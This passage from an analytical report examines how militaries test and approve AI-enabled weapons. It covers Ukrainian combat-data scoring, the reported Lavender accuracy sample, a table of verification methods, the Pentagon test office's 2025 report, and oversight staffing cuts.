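Ukraine has partly replaced acceptance tests with results from the front. Its units upload video of their strikes, earn points for confirmed hits, and exchange the points for more drones, so designs that work attract orders. According to a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, drone strikes succeeded 10–20% of the time under manual control and 70–80% of the time with autonomous guidance on the final approach.

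Combat data come from the real operational profile, which is a great advantage over range data, but they have serious gaps. A unit has little reason to upload a miss, and a video of a successful strike doesn't show how often the guidance would lock on to the wrong vehicle. The higher success rate may also come mostly from resistance to jamming rather than better recognition.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* described a check close to a statistical acceptance test. According to its sources, Israeli intelligence officers checked a random sample of several hundred people whom a system called Lavender had marked as militants and found the system about 90% accurate. The army then approved it for general use. The Israeli military disputes this account and says Lavender is a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence.

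If the account is right, the sample was large enough to estimate average accuracy. With 300 people, the 95% interval would run from about 86% to 93%. But *+972* also reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. The sample could be used to estimate the error rate, but not to determine whether that rate was acceptable. Lavender was a tool for choosing targets rather than a component of a weapon.

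Public evidence from Britain and France consists mainly of policy and tools, such as Britain's JSP 936 and France's PyRAT verifier. Neither country appears to have published a weapon approval that cites these methods.

Chinese researchers reported in 2023 that a small drone under AI control had beaten a remotely piloted one in a real dogfight lasting about 90 seconds. The result shows the AI's skill but gives little information about how China decides whether to field such a system.

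### How far each method has travelled

The table gives the furthest of the four stages that public evidence supports, first for learned components and then for other military systems.

| Method | Learned components | Other systems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Tool | Does not apply | Research programs such as DeepXplore |
| Designed experiments | Tool | Test programme | Standard statistical software; the Pentagon's test office promotes them for operational tests |
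| Combinatorial arrays | Tool | Tool | NIST's ACTS; experiments for the Army Research Laboratory used images of digits |
| Scenario search | Tool | Test programme | The 2017 Keyport trial |
| Simulation accreditation | Guidance | Fielding decision | DoD's policy covers learned components; the F-35 simulator's results preceded full-rate production |
| Statistical acceptance tests | Fielding decision, on a disputed report | Fielding decision | The reported Lavender sample; armies routinely accept ammunition by sampling |
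| Rare-event estimation | Tool | Tool | Researchers have tried importance sampling on a self-driving system |
| Formal proof | Tool | Tool | ACAS Xu benchmarks; DARPA's research on underwater vehicles |
| Run-time monitors | Test programme | Fielding decision | X-62A and XQ-58A flights; Auto GCAS has flown on F-16s since 2014 |

Run-time monitors have probably advanced furthest because test teams need them as soon as they fly an unproven network, to protect the aircraft. Covering arrays and proofs mainly help whoever must later decide whether to trust the network.

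### The Pentagon test office's 2025 report

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, published its annual report for fiscal 2025 in March 2026. The report has separate chapters on dozens of programmes, but none on the CCA, Maven or aided target recognition. Its discussion of AI is mainly about a shortage of test resources. DOT&E wants a credible synthetic range where autonomous systems can run in simulation with their real software and hardware. It also says testers need more expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. During the fiscal year, DOT&E completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

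The general results show that ordinary testing is already hard. DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. It rejected one test plan and one programme's master plan because there were too few resources to accredit the simulations. In 10 of 28 system reports, it had too little data to judge at least one of effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

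The makers of a chemical-agent detector covered in the report changed its algorithms to improve detection and reduce false alarms. DOT&E removed the programme from oversight in July 2025, saying that development had stabilised, although a check of the updates with soldiers was still to come that autumn. DOT&E doesn't describe the algorithms as learned, but retraining a neural network to make similar changes would make much of its earlier test evidence out of date.

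### The senior-review record

There is no public confirmation that any weapon has completed the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous weapons. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no programme had met the criteria by then, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for any that had.

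The Pentagon has since become less open. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that in 2023 the Pentagon repeatedly declined to say whether any system had been reviewed. One senior official said that the process had started but that the details were classified.

The CCA may become an important case. The directive does not cover early science and technology work. Breaking Defense placed the CCA at that stage in 2023, but the programme has since moved into production. The CCA might still not need a review if a person selects each target and the drone only carries out the attack.

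### Immature methods or missing resources

One explanation for this record is that the newer methods aren't ready. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging". The weaknesses of neuron coverage and closed-loop proofs described earlier support this explanation. So does the X-62A, since DARPA had money and expert staff, yet the published accounts describe simulation, monitors and live flights, and no proof about a learned pilot.

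The other explanation is that programmes lack the time, tools and staff. Bertuca's *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (2025) reported DOT&E's finding that testers lacked the right facilities, tools or expertise for AI. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon's test policies mostly did not require its two largest types of weapons programme to involve testers early or to test in repeated rounds. Both practices are especially useful for a component that developers keep retraining.

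In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, though the number had recovered to 45 by September. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office also lost the directorate that handled emerging technologies. DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast track to fielding.

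GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the staff remaining after the cuts had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that officials had told GAO this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify any weapon that troops had already received with such faults. The cuts can't explain why programmes made so little visible use of the newer methods before 2025.

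A shortage of staff and the immaturity of the methods seem to explain different omissions. More staff would not enable today's verification software to prove that a large learned pilot is safe in combat. But immaturity is a poor reason for leaving out a covering array, a sample-size calculation or a comparison of paired live and simulated images, because all three are well understood. The first two take only a few hours on an ordinary computer. Programmes may be using these methods without saying so, since press releases announce first flights and rarely describe test designs.
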